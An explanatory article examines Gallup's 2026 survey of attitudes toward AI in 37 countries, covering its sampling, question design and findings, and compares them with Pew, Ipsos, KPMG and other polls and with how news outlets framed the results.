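# Gallup's 2026 poll on feelings about AI in 37 countries

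## How Gallup asked people in 37 countries about AI

The American polling company Gallup has so far published results for 37 countries from its 2026 survey on artificial intelligence (AI). In 34 of them, more adults reported positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

Gallup conducted the survey with Microsoft and released these first results on 22 September 2026. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, the Gallup scientist Diego-Rosell (2026) summarized them as showing more optimism than concern, with wide differences in use and trust and a lot of worry in Western countries. In *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) led with the count of 34 out of 37 countries. The meaning of that count depends on whom Gallup surveyed and which answers it offered.

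### The World Poll

Gallup included its AI questions in the World Poll, a survey it has run every year since 2005. Gallup says the poll covers more than 140 countries in over 145 languages and asks more than 100 questions a year about how people live and feel. Outside partners have added questions before. Lloyd's Register Foundation, for example, runs a study of risk and safety inside the World Poll every two years, according to its *About the Poll*. The edition published in 2026 used 143,459 interviews in 140 countries, or roughly 1,025 per country. Gallup's arrangement with Microsoft is therefore not unusual, although Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in the answers.

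Gallup put its AI questions to about 1,000 people in each of the 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The published results cover about a quarter of the 140 or more countries Gallup plans to reach, and do not yet include India, Australia or Malaysia.

The World Poll counts anyone aged 15 or older as an adult. Gallup aims to represent the whole civilian population outside institutions, including people in rural areas, and excludes only places where interviewers would be in danger and some thinly populated islands. It interviews people by phone in countries where phones reach at least 80% of the population or where phone surveys are customary, including the United States, Canada and Western Europe. In most of Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, interviewers visit people at home.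 Phone interviews take about half an hour and home interviews about an hour.

For home visits, Gallup first draws clusters of households at random, giving populous places a higher chance of selection where it has population figures. Within each cluster, the interviewer follows a random route to pick households and tries each one up to three times, at different hours and if possible on different days, before going to a substitute. The interviewer then selects the person in the household who had the most recent birthday, or the person indicated by a selection table (a "Kish grid"). For phone surveys, Gallup dials random numbers or draws from a nationally representative list. It then weights the answers so that groups who were harder to reach count for their true share of the population. In a few Middle Eastern and Asian countries, interviewers must be of the same gender as the people they interview,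 and Gallup uses quotas at the last step of selection.

With some exceptions, the result is a probability sample, meaning one drawn at random from the population. The alternative is an opt-in panel, which people join themselves, usually online. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an example of how much results from the two can differ. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, an American survey institute, asked the same question of a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

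The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. The World Poll's true margins are somewhat larger, because weighting and interviewing neighbours in clusters both add noise. Gallup normally collects at least 2,000 interviews in some very large countries, such as China and Russia, which would reduce the simple figure to about 2 points. Chance could therefore explain a lead of one or two points in a single country, but not a lead of thirty.

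### How Gallup made the questions

The same questions had to work in countries where most people have used AI and in countries where few have heard of it. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe how Gallup tested its drafts in November and December 2025 on 48 AI users and non-users in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. These were cognitive interviews, which focus less on the answer than on how the person reached it, including how they understood the question, what they remembered and how they came to a judgment. Interviewing 48 people can reveal questions that don't work, though the sample is too small to show what people in each country think of AI.

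Local interviewers first asked people what AI meant to them, without suggesting answers. Most participants talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the prediction systems that businesses use. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general, even when they had other tools in mind.

Gallup then tried out definitions of AI. An abstract one, "AI enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking", confused people more than it helped. Lau and Nugroho don't explain why, but a likely reason is that it covers many things the participants had never thought of as AI. The final version lists common uses (writing text, making images, audio and video, answering questions) and names particular tools, with examples that Gallup chose for each country.

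Because of this choice, someone who told Gallup that AI worries them was probably thinking of chatbots and image generators, and much less of, say, software that screens loan applications. The wording also varies slightly between countries, since the named tools differ. Gallup says the World Poll as a whole asks people the same questions "every time, in the same way", but here it gave up a little consistency to make the question understandable. Lau and Nugroho said that during the 2026 interviews Gallup would monitor, among other things, whether the answers remain comparable across countries.

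Gallup asks people whether they are aware of AI, and those who are not skip the questions on use and attitudes. Someone who has never heard of AI has no feelings about it to report, and an answer given out of politeness would only add noise. The awareness question also lets Gallup track how knowledge of AI spreads over the years. Every percentage about feelings therefore describes only adults who said they had heard of AI. RedUSERS's *La IA despierta más optimismo que pesimismo* (2026) reports that this group makes up 96% of adults in Singapore, so the restriction hardly matters there. In Malawi it makes up 12%. Out of about 1,000 interviews there, some 120 people would have gone on to say how AI makes them feel, and the simple margin of error for 120 people is about 9 points.

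Many adults who are aware of AI have never used it, and Gallup wasn't sure at first that it made sense to ask them for opinions. In test interviews, nonusers knew less than users, but many gave reasoned answers; one in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Lau and Nugroho call this encouraging but don't draw a firm conclusion, which seems right because nonusers can make up a large share of a country's results. In Malawi, only 3% of adults have ever used AI, and about three quarters of the Malawians whose feelings appear in the results had never used it. In Singapore, where 79% of adults have used AI, fewer than one in five aware adults had never used it.

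The interviews also led Gallup to change its question about how often people use AI. Gallup had planned to make "daily" the top answer, but found that this grouped people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day. The two groups have very different habits and feelings, so the final scale separates them.

The most consequential change was to the question about feelings. Gallup's draft asked people whether, when they thought about the future, AI made them "feel more hopeful or more worried". This is a balance question, which asks people to compare their feelings and report which is stronger. Pew uses one too, with the answers "more concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned" and a middle option for people who feel both equally. Gallup's draft had no middle option, and participants kept refusing to pick a side. A woman in India said that she was 70% hopeful and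 30% worried. A man in South Africa was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid of what a machine that knows people's weaknesses might do. A British participant was not very worried personally but did worry about the jobs of people early in their careers. Another Indian participant found AI dangerous for now but thought it might get better.

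So Gallup dropped the choice between hope and worry and asked a separate yes/no question about each feeling. The woman in India can now say yes to both a pleasant feeling and worry, but she can no longer convey her 70/30 split, because a yes doesn't show how strong a feeling is. How much this change in format affects the headline result is a large, separate question. The questionnaire seems to address the participants' other two complaints, about self versus others and present versus future, through separate questions about what people expect from AI, which distinguish its effect on their daily life from its effect on their country. According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), the survey also covers awareness, frequency of use and trust. Trust here means only whether people trust AI to give accurate information.

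Lau and Nugroho give happy, sad and worried as examples of the feelings Gallup asked about, so there were probably others. Press reports add curiosity. Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, a Russian account of the release, reports that curiosity was the most common feeling and worry the most common unpleasant one. Begeek counts curiosity as a positive feeling, which is doubtful because a person can be curious about something they dread.

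### What the percentages count

Gallup uses the yes/no answers to calculate two figures for each country. The positive share is the percentage of aware adults who reported at least one positive feeling, and the negative share is the percentage who reported at least one negative feeling. One person can count in both. For example, if four out of ten aware adults are only curious, three are curious and worried, two are only worried, and one feels neither, the positive share is 70% and the negative share is 50%, which add up to 120%.

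This country would count among the 34 because four people had only positive feelings and two had only negative ones. The three people with mixed feelings don't affect the result, since they raise both shares equally. Likewise, in the real data, "more positive than negative" means that more people in a country had only positive feelings than only negative ones, however many felt both.

Gallup summarizes results for the 37 countries with the median, the middle value when the countries are ranked. For example, RedUSERS reports that daily use of AI is 46% in Singapore, 37% in Israel, 35% in China, 31% in Malta and 23% in the United States. The median of these five figures is 35%. Population doesn't affect the median, so Malta, with about half a million people, counts as much as China. The median therefore describes a typical country rather than a typical person.

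The median positive share was 72% and the median negative share 41%, Antipov reports. These two numbers are enough to show that mixed feelings are real and not just a possibility of the format. With 37 countries the median is the nineteenth value, so at least 19 countries had a positive share of 72% or more, and at least 19 had a negative share of 41% or more. Nineteen and nineteen make 38. At least one country must therefore be in both groups, and there at least 13% of aware adults reported feelings of both kinds. (The true overlap is probably larger and more widespread, but the medians alone can't establish that.)

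Gallup told Gault that it counts someone with a job as a daily user if they use AI every day for either work or personal reasons, and someone without a job if they use it every day. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a recipe each evening but never uses AI at work therefore counts, while an accountant who relies on it four days a week does not. Unlike the figures on feelings, those on awareness and use cover all adults in a country, including those who have never heard of AI.

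The median share of people who have used AI at least once is 43%, as Antipov reports. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 57% have never used it. Gault's press report mistakenly gives 43% as the median share of daily users. Daily use is far lower, averaging 29% in the seven rich Western countries that Gallup singled out for high worry (it calls them the "Worried West") and 17% in the other thirty.

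## What the poll found

Positive feelings about AI are common in almost all 37 countries. Fewer people expect AI to help their country, and fewer still put much trust in the information it gives them. The table combines figures from Gallup's release as reported by Antipov, Begeek, RedUSERS and Gil (2026), in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*. The first three rows cover all adults, and the rest cover only aware adults.

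| | Median across countries | Single countries |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of AI | 81% | Singapore 96%, Brazil 81%, Colombia 57%, Ecuador 57%, Malawi 12% |
| Have ever used AI | 43% | Singapore 79%, Malawi 3% |
| Use AI daily | (average: about 19%) | Singapore 46%, Israel 37%, China 35%, Malta 31%, Canada 29%, United States 23%, Ecuador 21%, Brazil 19%, Colombia 17%, Malawi 1% |
| At least one positive feeling | 72% | China 90%, Singapore 89%, Kenya 87% |
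| At least one negative feeling | 41% | United States at least 74% |
| Worried | 41% or less | United States 74%, Netherlands 67%, Canada 64%, United Kingdom 63%, New Zealand 61%, Ireland 60%, Malta 57% |
| Expect AI to improve their daily life | above 50% | China 93%, Singapore 83% |
| Expect AI to help their country | 50% or less | China 93%, Vietnam 91%, Singapore 77%, Nigeria 68%, United States 36%, Egypt 35%, Bangladesh 34% |
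| Trust AI's accuracy "completely" or "a lot" | 36% | China 58%; also above 50% in Israel, Vietnam and Nigeria |

Some cells show a limit or an average, derived from other published results, instead of a median. For example, everyone who is worried is counted in the negative share, so the median for worry can't be higher than 41%.

### Feelings

Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (92%). China, Singapore and Kenya had the highest positive shares, but their results are too close to rank with about 1,000 interviews per country. The median positive share was 31 points higher than the median negative share. This gap can differ slightly from the typical country's lead, because the country with the median positive share may not be near the middle for negative feelings.

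Curiosity was by far the most common feeling, and Begeek counts it as positive. If it is counted that way, someone who is only curious about AI raises the positive share as much as someone who is delighted with it. It is unclear how many of the 34 countries would still lean positive if curiosity were left out.

Gault doesn't give the shares for the three exceptions (the United States, Egypt and Palestine), but at least 74% of aware Americans reported a negative feeling, since 74% said that AI worries them.

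Worry, the most common negative feeling, was most widespread in the United States. The Netherlands came second with 67%, seven points lower. That gap is larger than chance would normally produce between two samples of this size (the simple margin of error for the difference is about four points). The order of Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Ireland, all between 60% and 64%, is much less certain. Together with Malta, these countries make up Gallup's "Worried West". In each, worry alone was more common than all negative feelings combined were in the median country.

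Six of the seven are nonetheless among the 34 countries that lean positive. In the Netherlands, 67% of aware adults were worried, so at least that many had a negative feeling, and an even larger share had a positive one. The two shares add up to more than 134%, so at least 34% of aware adults must have reported feelings of both kinds. The same calculation gives at least 28% in Canada, 26% in the United Kingdom, 22% in New Zealand, 20% in Ireland and 14% in Malta. Gil is right that people in much of the world outside the West feel optimistic, but by Gallup's count of feelings, most of the worried Western countries also lean positive, though with far more worry.

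A country can also be among the exceptions without very high worry. According to Gil, the seven Western countries all rank in the top eight for worry, so at least one of Egypt and Palestine must fall outside the top eight. In that country, worry was no more common than in Malta, yet more people reported negative feelings than positive ones. Either few people there felt anything good about AI, or many felt something bad other than worry, such as sadness.

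### Expectations

In 25 countries, most adults aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives. Chalfant reports that majorities expect it to help their country in only 18. So in at least seven countries, most aware adults expect AI to be good for them personally, but no majority expects it to be good for the country. The British participant in Gallup's test interviews had made the same distinction. In China the share is 93% on both questions, and in Singapore the gap is small.

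Gil gives a higher count for the question about the country, with optimists outnumbering pessimists in 29 of the 37. Both counts can be right because some people gave neither answer, so in 11 countries optimists outnumbered pessimists without being a majority. For the same reason, the 36% figure for the United States doesn't mean that the other 64% expect AI to harm the country.

In the other eight countries, pessimists were at least as numerous as optimists. Negative feelings were more common than positive ones in only three countries, so in at least five of these eight, people's feelings leaned positive but their expectations for their country did not. A person can be curious about a chatbot, or enjoy using it, and still doubt that the country will be better off.

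Countries differ far more on this question than on feelings about AI in general. The share of aware adults who expect AI to help their country runs from 93% in China and 91% in Vietnam down to 34% in Bangladesh. The United States, Egypt and Bangladesh are within two points of each other, so the United States is near the bottom, but its position as third-lowest is uncertain. RedUSERS also places Malawi below the United States, while Gil lists only Egypt and Bangladesh below it. Malawi's exact rank means little because its sample included only about 120 aware adults. For Singapore, RedUSERS gives 69%, but Begeek and Gil both give 77%, the figure in the table.

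RedUSERS summarizes these results as more optimism in Asia and less in the West and Africa. China, Vietnam and Singapore fit this pattern, but Bangladesh and Nigeria don't. Bangladesh has the lowest figure Gil reports, and in Nigeria 68% expect AI to help the country, almost twice the American share.

### Awareness and use

Gallup describes AI adoption as a ladder, on which people first hear of AI, then try it, then use it more often. Singapore ranks highest in the survey on every rung, and more than half of Singaporeans who have ever tried AI now use it daily. At the other end, 1% of Malawians use it daily. That is about ten of the 1,000 people interviewed, so Gallup can say that daily use is very rare in Malawi but can say little about who the daily users are.

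Most countries lie between these two, and Brazil is close to typical. Its 81% awareness equals the median, and its 19% daily use is about average for the 37 countries.

Daily use of AI doesn't simply follow awareness. In Ecuador, 43% of adults have never heard of AI, but 21% use it every day, which is more than a third of those who have heard of it. In Brazil, far more people have heard of AI, but fewer than a quarter of them use it daily. Ecuador's 21% is within the margin of error of the 23% in the United States.

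The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is well behind Singapore, Israel and China in daily use. At 23%, it is also behind the rest of the Worried West, a group of seven countries where daily use averages 29%. Canada is at 29% and Malta at 31%, so the other four must average about 30%.

These figures also confirm that Gault, writing for the technology site 404 Media, was wrong to give 43% as the median for daily use. That is the median for *ever* having used AI. Singapore has the highest share of daily users, at 46%, and Israel is next at 37%, so the median for daily use must be below 43%.

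The group averages also rule out a median of 43%. At least 19 countries would need daily use of 43% or more, and their figures alone would add up to at least 19 × 43 = 817. But the averages of 29% in the seven Western countries and 17% in the other thirty imply a total of only 7 × 29 + 30 × 17 = 713 for all 37. Dividing 713 by 37 gives the average of about 19% in the table, so Gault's version makes daily use of AI look more than twice as common as it is.

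### Trust

In the median country, 36% of aware adults trust AI's accuracy completely or a lot, which is half the median positive share. Only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria do most aware adults trust it that much. Even in China, where nearly everyone expects AI to help the country, the figure is 58%. In Singapore, 77% of aware adults expect AI to help the country, but at most half trust AI's accuracy that much.

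Gil reports that in 35 of the 37 countries, more people expect AI to help their country than strongly trust it to be accurate. Gallup, as quoted by Gault, interprets this to mean that people can see a lot of potential in AI and still be unsure whether they can rely on what it tells them.

Low trust is weak evidence that people dislike AI. Antipov points out that AI models sometimes produce made-up facts and references in a confident tone, so someone who checks a chatbot's answers may be a satisfied user who has learned how it fails. People who chose an answer short of "a lot" don't necessarily distrust AI, either.

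The 36% also includes many people with no experience of their own to go on. In a country that sat at both medians, 81 of every 100 adults would have heard of AI and 43 would have used it. Nearly half of the people answering the trust question there would never have tried the thing they were judging. (People who use AI often do trust it more, though the survey can't show which causes which.)

### Opposite headlines from the same data

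On the morning of 23 September, two American news sites published articles about these results within three hours of each other. Semafor headlined Chalfant's article "Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds". 404 Media's headline was "Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway".

Semafor and 404 Media mostly chose different things to count. Semafor counted countries and used the question about feelings, which had the most favourable result. Semafor's Chalfant contrasted the findings with the mood in Washington, where AI doom scenarios and opposition to data centers were dominating the conversation. 404 Media's headline focused on the United States, the most worried of the 37 countries. Both choices are defensible, and the articles differ less than their headlines. Gault's article for 404 Media begins by saying that most people who use AI feel good about it,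 then turns to the United States. That wording is slightly off, because the results on feelings include people who have never used AI.

The 404 Media headline overstates the reported results. Gallup asked about people's expectations for their own lives and their own country, not for the world. The headline also seems to treat using AI as loving it, and "love it" has even less support. Fewer than one in four American adults use AI daily, and the United States is one of only three countries where more people reported negative feelings than positive ones.

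Semafor's headline is closer to the data, though "adults worldwide" is too broad for a poll that covered 37 countries and put the question only to people who had heard of AI. The headline also depends on which result comes first. Chalfant's article reports that majorities in 18 countries expect AI to help their country. A headline based on that result could have said, just as accurately, that in most countries surveyed no majority believes AI will be good for the nation.

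Other outlets focused on the contrast between the United States and the rest of the world. Gil wrote in a Gizmodo headline that Americans are much more worried than everyone else, while GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026) made the same comparison in terms of optimism. The Spanish news agency EFE, in a story carried by ABC Color, paired optimism with the finding that most people had never used AI. Antipov's headline for Russian readers contrasted mass use of AI with fear of its consequences. That description fits the Worried West fairly well, but not a median country where more than half of adults have never used AI and at most 41% of those who have heard of it are worried.

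## The case that most of the world leans positive

Gallup presents its results as broadly good news about AI, and Diego-Rosell called the optimism "globally widespread" in the release. Four days later, GZERO Media published a segment about the survey from the UN General Assembly, featuring Gallup's head, Jon Clifton, and Teresa Hutson of Microsoft. In its headline, GZERO took the world's greater optimism as settled and left open only the reason for it.

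The best argument for this reading is how different the 34 countries are. They include China, the Netherlands, Singapore, Malawi, Brazil and Bangladesh, and have no obvious income level, religion or form of government in common. Daily AI use ranges from almost nobody in some of them to a third of adults or more in others.

In 25 countries, most adults aware of AI also expect it to improve their daily lives, an answer that curiosity alone wouldn't explain. That is fewer than the 34 countries where positive feelings lead, but this measure is stricter because it requires a majority, not just a lead.

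Supporters of this reading also argue that debate about AI relies too heavily on American opinion, which gives the impression that people dislike AI. Roser compared five differently worded surveys of Americans, and in each one more people were negative than positive. Among Gallup's 37 countries, negative views outnumbered positive ones only in Egypt and Palestine. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he noted that he had not yet seen results from Germany or France.

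Diego-Rosell also suggested that Egypt and Palestine might be exceptions because people who already live with a lot of worry and stress may carry some of it into their answers about AI. He said the data can't separate the general stress from feelings about AI itself. The same reasoning could weaken the case that most of the world leans positive, because people in happier countries may give more positive answers about AI too. Gallup could check this, since the World Poll also asks people how they feel in general.

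### The Google and Ipsos survey

Google commissioned a similar survey from the polling company Ipsos, which interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that 53% were more excited about AI's possibilities and 46% were more concerned about its risks.

The question asked people to weigh excitement against concern and offered no middle option. In the full results from Ipsos, 16% chose "excited" and 37% "mostly excited" but somewhat concerned, while 28% were mostly concerned but somewhat excited and 18% simply concerned. Nearly two thirds gave a mixed answer, and the positive lead comes entirely from them, since slightly more people were simply concerned than simply excited.

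Adding up the two excited answers in each country gives the following split:

| Overall lean | Percentage excited or mostly excited |
|---|---|
| More excited (10 countries) | Nigeria 80, United Arab Emirates 71, India 69, Mexico 69, South Africa 65, South Korea 65, Brazil 61, Argentina 58, Poland 56, Singapore 56 |
| Even | Italy 50 |
| More concerned (10 countries) | Australia 47, Belgium 47, Germany 47, Spain 46, United Kingdom 45, Ireland 44, Japan 44, France 43, Canada 34, United States 33 |

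Google's 53% is an average in which each country counts about equally. The median, which Gallup uses, would be Italy's 50%, which is a tie. So Google's survey supports the claim that people in many countries are enthusiastic about AI, but it doesn't come close to reproducing Gallup's result of 34 out of 37 countries. Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland lean positive in Gallup's poll but toward concern in Google's.

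Counting people instead of countries would strengthen the case for a positive lean. The ten more excited countries have well over twice the population of the ten more concerned ones, mostly because of India. But outside the United States, Ipsos recruited respondents from online panels and by river sampling, which means inviting people while they browse the web. These methods miss everyone who is offline, including many people in India and Nigeria.

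Online samples probably also contain too many AI users, and in Google's survey 69% of users were more excited than concerned, compared with only 29% of nonusers. About 62% of Google's sample had used generative AI in the past year. In a country at both of Gallup's medians, 43 of every 81 adults aware of AI have ever used it, or about 53%. If users and nonusers there felt as they do in Google's survey, about 50% would be more excited than concerned (0.53 × 69 + 0.47 × 29). By this rough calculation, a modest surplus of users would be enough to produce Google's global lead of excitement over concern.

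Ipsos used a better sample in the United States, its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random. Some of the gap between Americans and everyone else could therefore come from the sampling method. But the method can't be the main explanation, because Ipsos drew its Canadian sample from the same kind of online sources it used in the other countries, and Canadians were almost exactly as concerned as Americans.

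### Benefits, drawbacks and jobs

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of data on AI, also seems to confirm that most of the world leans positive. In 2025, 59% of people across 30 countries agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022 and 55% in 2024. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement rose even in some fairly skeptical countries, by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France.

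Stanford's figures come from another Ipsos survey, the AI Monitor, which covered 23,216 adults in March and April 2025. The two sets of results are therefore less independent than they appear. The set of countries surveyed also changed over the years, so the global trend is less certain than the trend within Germany or France.

The question about benefits and drawbacks is still useful because it measures people's judgment of AI, and someone can be nervous about AI and still think it worth having, as many people evidently do. In the same survey, 52% said that AI products make them nervous, up from 39% in 2022. Ipsos's next edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found excitement and nervousness nearly equal worldwide, often in the same people.

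The AI Index also shows that people expect more from AI for themselves than for the society around them, a pattern Gallup later found too. Worldwide, 56% thought AI would save them time (78% in China). They were less sure that it would help their country's economy or job market, and only 40% expected it to improve their own job.

A third survey, like Gallup's, let people report both positive and negative emotions. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 68% were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. Optimism again led, but by 7 points, compared with the 31 points between Gallup's median positive and negative shares. One possible reason is that people can have "at least one positive feeling" about AI without being optimistic,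 particularly if curiosity counts as positive. The sample was again online, and Stanford HAI warns that respondents in Nigeria, for example, were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall.

Supporters of the optimistic reading can cite another Ipsos result from the AI Index, this one about jobs. In 2025, 56% of respondents thought it unlikely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 11% thought it very likely. Both shares were unchanged from 2024.

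People's confidence in their own jobs is weaker support than it seems. A bricklayer who doesn't expect AI to do their work can feel safe without thinking well of it. People can also believe that their own job is secure and that many others are not. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 37 countries, published five days before Gallup's, in which people were pessimistic about jobs in general and about economic inequality.

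### How exceptional the United States is

All of these surveys find Americans unusually negative, but they differ on whether Americans are alone in this. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Asked whether AI would make society better or worse, people in the United States and Canada gave the most negative answers on balance, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

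Together with the Google and Ipsos results, this suggests a range of opinion with the United States at one end and several rich countries close to it. Canada is next to it in both surveys. There is good evidence that American opinion is a poor guide to opinion in Nigeria or Vietnam. It is a better guide to opinion in Canada, and possibly in France and Germany, which are not among the 37 countries for which Gallup has published results.

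Evidence about young people fits the idea of an American exception better. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) covers Generation Z, roughly people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, and places young Americans among the most anxious. In China, 13% called the risks of AI "very serious", and the shares were similar in Italy (13%), the Netherlands (16%) and France (18%). The low Dutch figure is surprising because the Netherlands ranks second for worry in Gallup's poll. But the two surveys cover different age groups, and a person can worry about a risk without calling it very serious.

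### Whether the sponsors matter

Much of the evidence for global optimism about AI comes from surveys that Microsoft, Google and KPMG paid for or took part in. Microsoft and Google sell AI, and KPMG advises companies on adopting it, so all three benefit from the impression that the world wants it. That interest should be considered when weighing the survey results.

Invented numbers are the least likely problem, since polling companies depend on their reputation for accuracy. A sponsor has easier ways to affect the results, such as choosing the topics and the wording. In Google's survey, for example, 58% of people chose fostering innovation in science and medicine over "protecting industries through regulation", which 41% chose. But many people who favor regulation want it to protect the public, and that was not an option. In a different survey in the AI Index, 41% of Americans expected federal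 regulation of AI not to go far enough, and 27% expected it to go too far.

Another question in Google's survey asked people which of three descriptions fit them: already using AI a lot, open to using it more but wanting to be "more confident about how to use it", or not open to using it more even with greater confidence. Most people (57%) chose the second. The wording presents a lack of confidence as the main obstacle, and none of the options fits someone well who uses AI a little and is content with that.

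Sponsors also decide what to emphasize. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025) announced the previous year's results for Google. Ipsos and Google reported that the excited share had risen from 50% to 55% in the 16 countries surveyed in both years. A year later it was 53%, but the list of countries was somewhat different, so this isn't good evidence of a decline. Still, Google's 2026 article compares AI use and views on regulation, but not excitement, with earlier years, and it gives the American figure of 33% near the end.

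All these criticisms are possible because the questions and country results are public. Ipsos states at the top of its results that it did the work for Google, and it published the Ipsos (2025) results in the same way. Anyone can add up the columns and find that the countries split ten to ten. Readers can't tell from published tables which questions a sponsor left out, but the tables limit how much a flattering summary can misrepresent the answers.

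The sponsors' interests also explain some results better than others. A slanted question asked of everyone would tend to raise the positive share everywhere. It could inflate a count like 34 out of 37 by turning narrow negative balances into narrow positive ones. It would not easily explain why Nigerians are so much more enthusiastic than Canadians. Google and Microsoft have also both been associated with bad news about their home market, despite their sponsorship.

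Gallup has disclosed more about its questions than about its partnership with Microsoft. Lau and Nugroho explain how test interviews changed the questions and write that the survey was conducted "in partnership with Microsoft", but they don't mention who paid or whether Microsoft had a say in the wording. News outlets described Microsoft's role differently. Begeek wrote that Gallup did the survey for Microsoft, while EFE, in a story in ABC Color, wrote that the two companies carried it out together.

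Dropping the forced choice between hope and worry was probably the decision most favorable to AI companies, but Gallup had a documented reason for it from its test interviews. Gallup also reportedly counts curiosity as a positive feeling, which is harder to defend. An outsider with each person's yes/no answers to the feeling questions could recount the 34 countries without curiosity.

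## The case that concern outweighs enthusiasm

Five days before Gallup's release, Pew Research Center published a survey of 37 countries that left a gloomier impression. In most of those countries, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered people who were more excited than concerned. Many more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. In all 37, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than narrow it.

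### Pew's 37 countries

Pew probably asked about AI in its Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey. Baptist News Global (2026), which covered that survey's findings on Israel, reports that Pew questioned 44,657 people face to face, by phone and online, mostly after the attack on Iran in February. That would be about 1,200 people per country, slightly more than in Gallup's poll. Pew's US figure seems to come from a separate survey of 3,488 adults in late June, since the share of concerned Americans is 52% in both. Gallup interviewed people between April and July, so events between the two polls are unlikely to explain why their results differ.

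Pew asked people whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives a median of 37% who were more concerned and 41% who were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in Australia (53%), the United States (52%), Brazil (52%) and Canada (50%), according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the results. So more than half of people were mainly concerned in only three of the 37 countries.

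The case for concern is stronger when it compares the concerned with the excited and leaves out people in between. АПН lists five countries where the excited outnumbered the concerned: Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. TechSpot names only Israel, perhaps because the leads in the other four were small enough to be due to chance. Even by АПН's count, the concerned at least matched the excited in the other 32 countries.

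Even in the five exceptions, fewer than a third of people were more excited than concerned: 29% in Israel, 27% in Ghana, 25% in Nigeria, 21% in South Korea and 10% in Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, even fewer were more concerned than excited, so more than 80% must have felt both equally or given no answer.

Pew's own presentation was fairly restrained. Lippert and three colleagues put job losses in the headline and "growing concern in some places" in the subtitle. The summary described feelings about AI as a mix of concern and excitement, and used the word "pessimism" only for jobs and inequality.

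### Jobs and inequality

Pew asked people what AI would do to the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 13% expected not much difference, while 25% were not sure. "Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. Coincidentally, Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in the same number of countries.

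Thailand, the Philippines and Nigeria were the exceptions. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people said they were unsure than said they expected job losses. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer, which is effectively a tie.

Southern (2026) points out in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to cut jobs. In South Korea and Australia, 76% expected fewer jobs, followed by 71% in the United States, 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and the United Kingdom, and 60% in France. Pew found the same divide in concern about AI.

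Part of the gap in job expectations comes from how many people have an opinion. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. Uncertainty could also make whole countries look less pessimistic than they are. Among people with an opinion, roughly two thirds in a typical country expect fewer jobs (46 out of 68, though medians don't add up exactly). But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because Nigerians who expected a change were evenly split between more and fewer jobs.

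People who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to expect it to cut jobs. Someone who thinks the world is more worried than Gallup suggests could therefore predict that people in Malawi or Bangladesh will become more pessimistic as they learn about AI. Pew's 2025 survey makes that prediction less certain, because it found that people with less education and people who used the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. The people with the most exposure to AI may therefore be gloomier about jobs but less concerned about AI overall.

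In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, whereas Gallup's results never leaned the same way everywhere. АПН reports that the expectation of a wider gap was most common in South Korea (54%), Australia (52%), the United States (46%), Greece (42%) and Canada (41%). In most countries, no more than 10% expected AI to narrow the gap. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, at 24%. South Korea and Australia were the only countries where more than half expected the gap to widen.

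South Korea shows why these expectations aren't a reliable measure of feelings. It ranked first or tied for first in expecting both job losses and inequality, but it was also one of the few countries where the excited outnumbered the concerned. Many South Koreans evidently think AI will eliminate jobs and mostly benefit the rich, yet aren't especially upset about AI in general. Perhaps they expect to be among the winners, or think the benefits outweigh the harms. Expecting job losses is therefore good evidence that people see a problem coming, but weaker evidence that they wish AI would go away.

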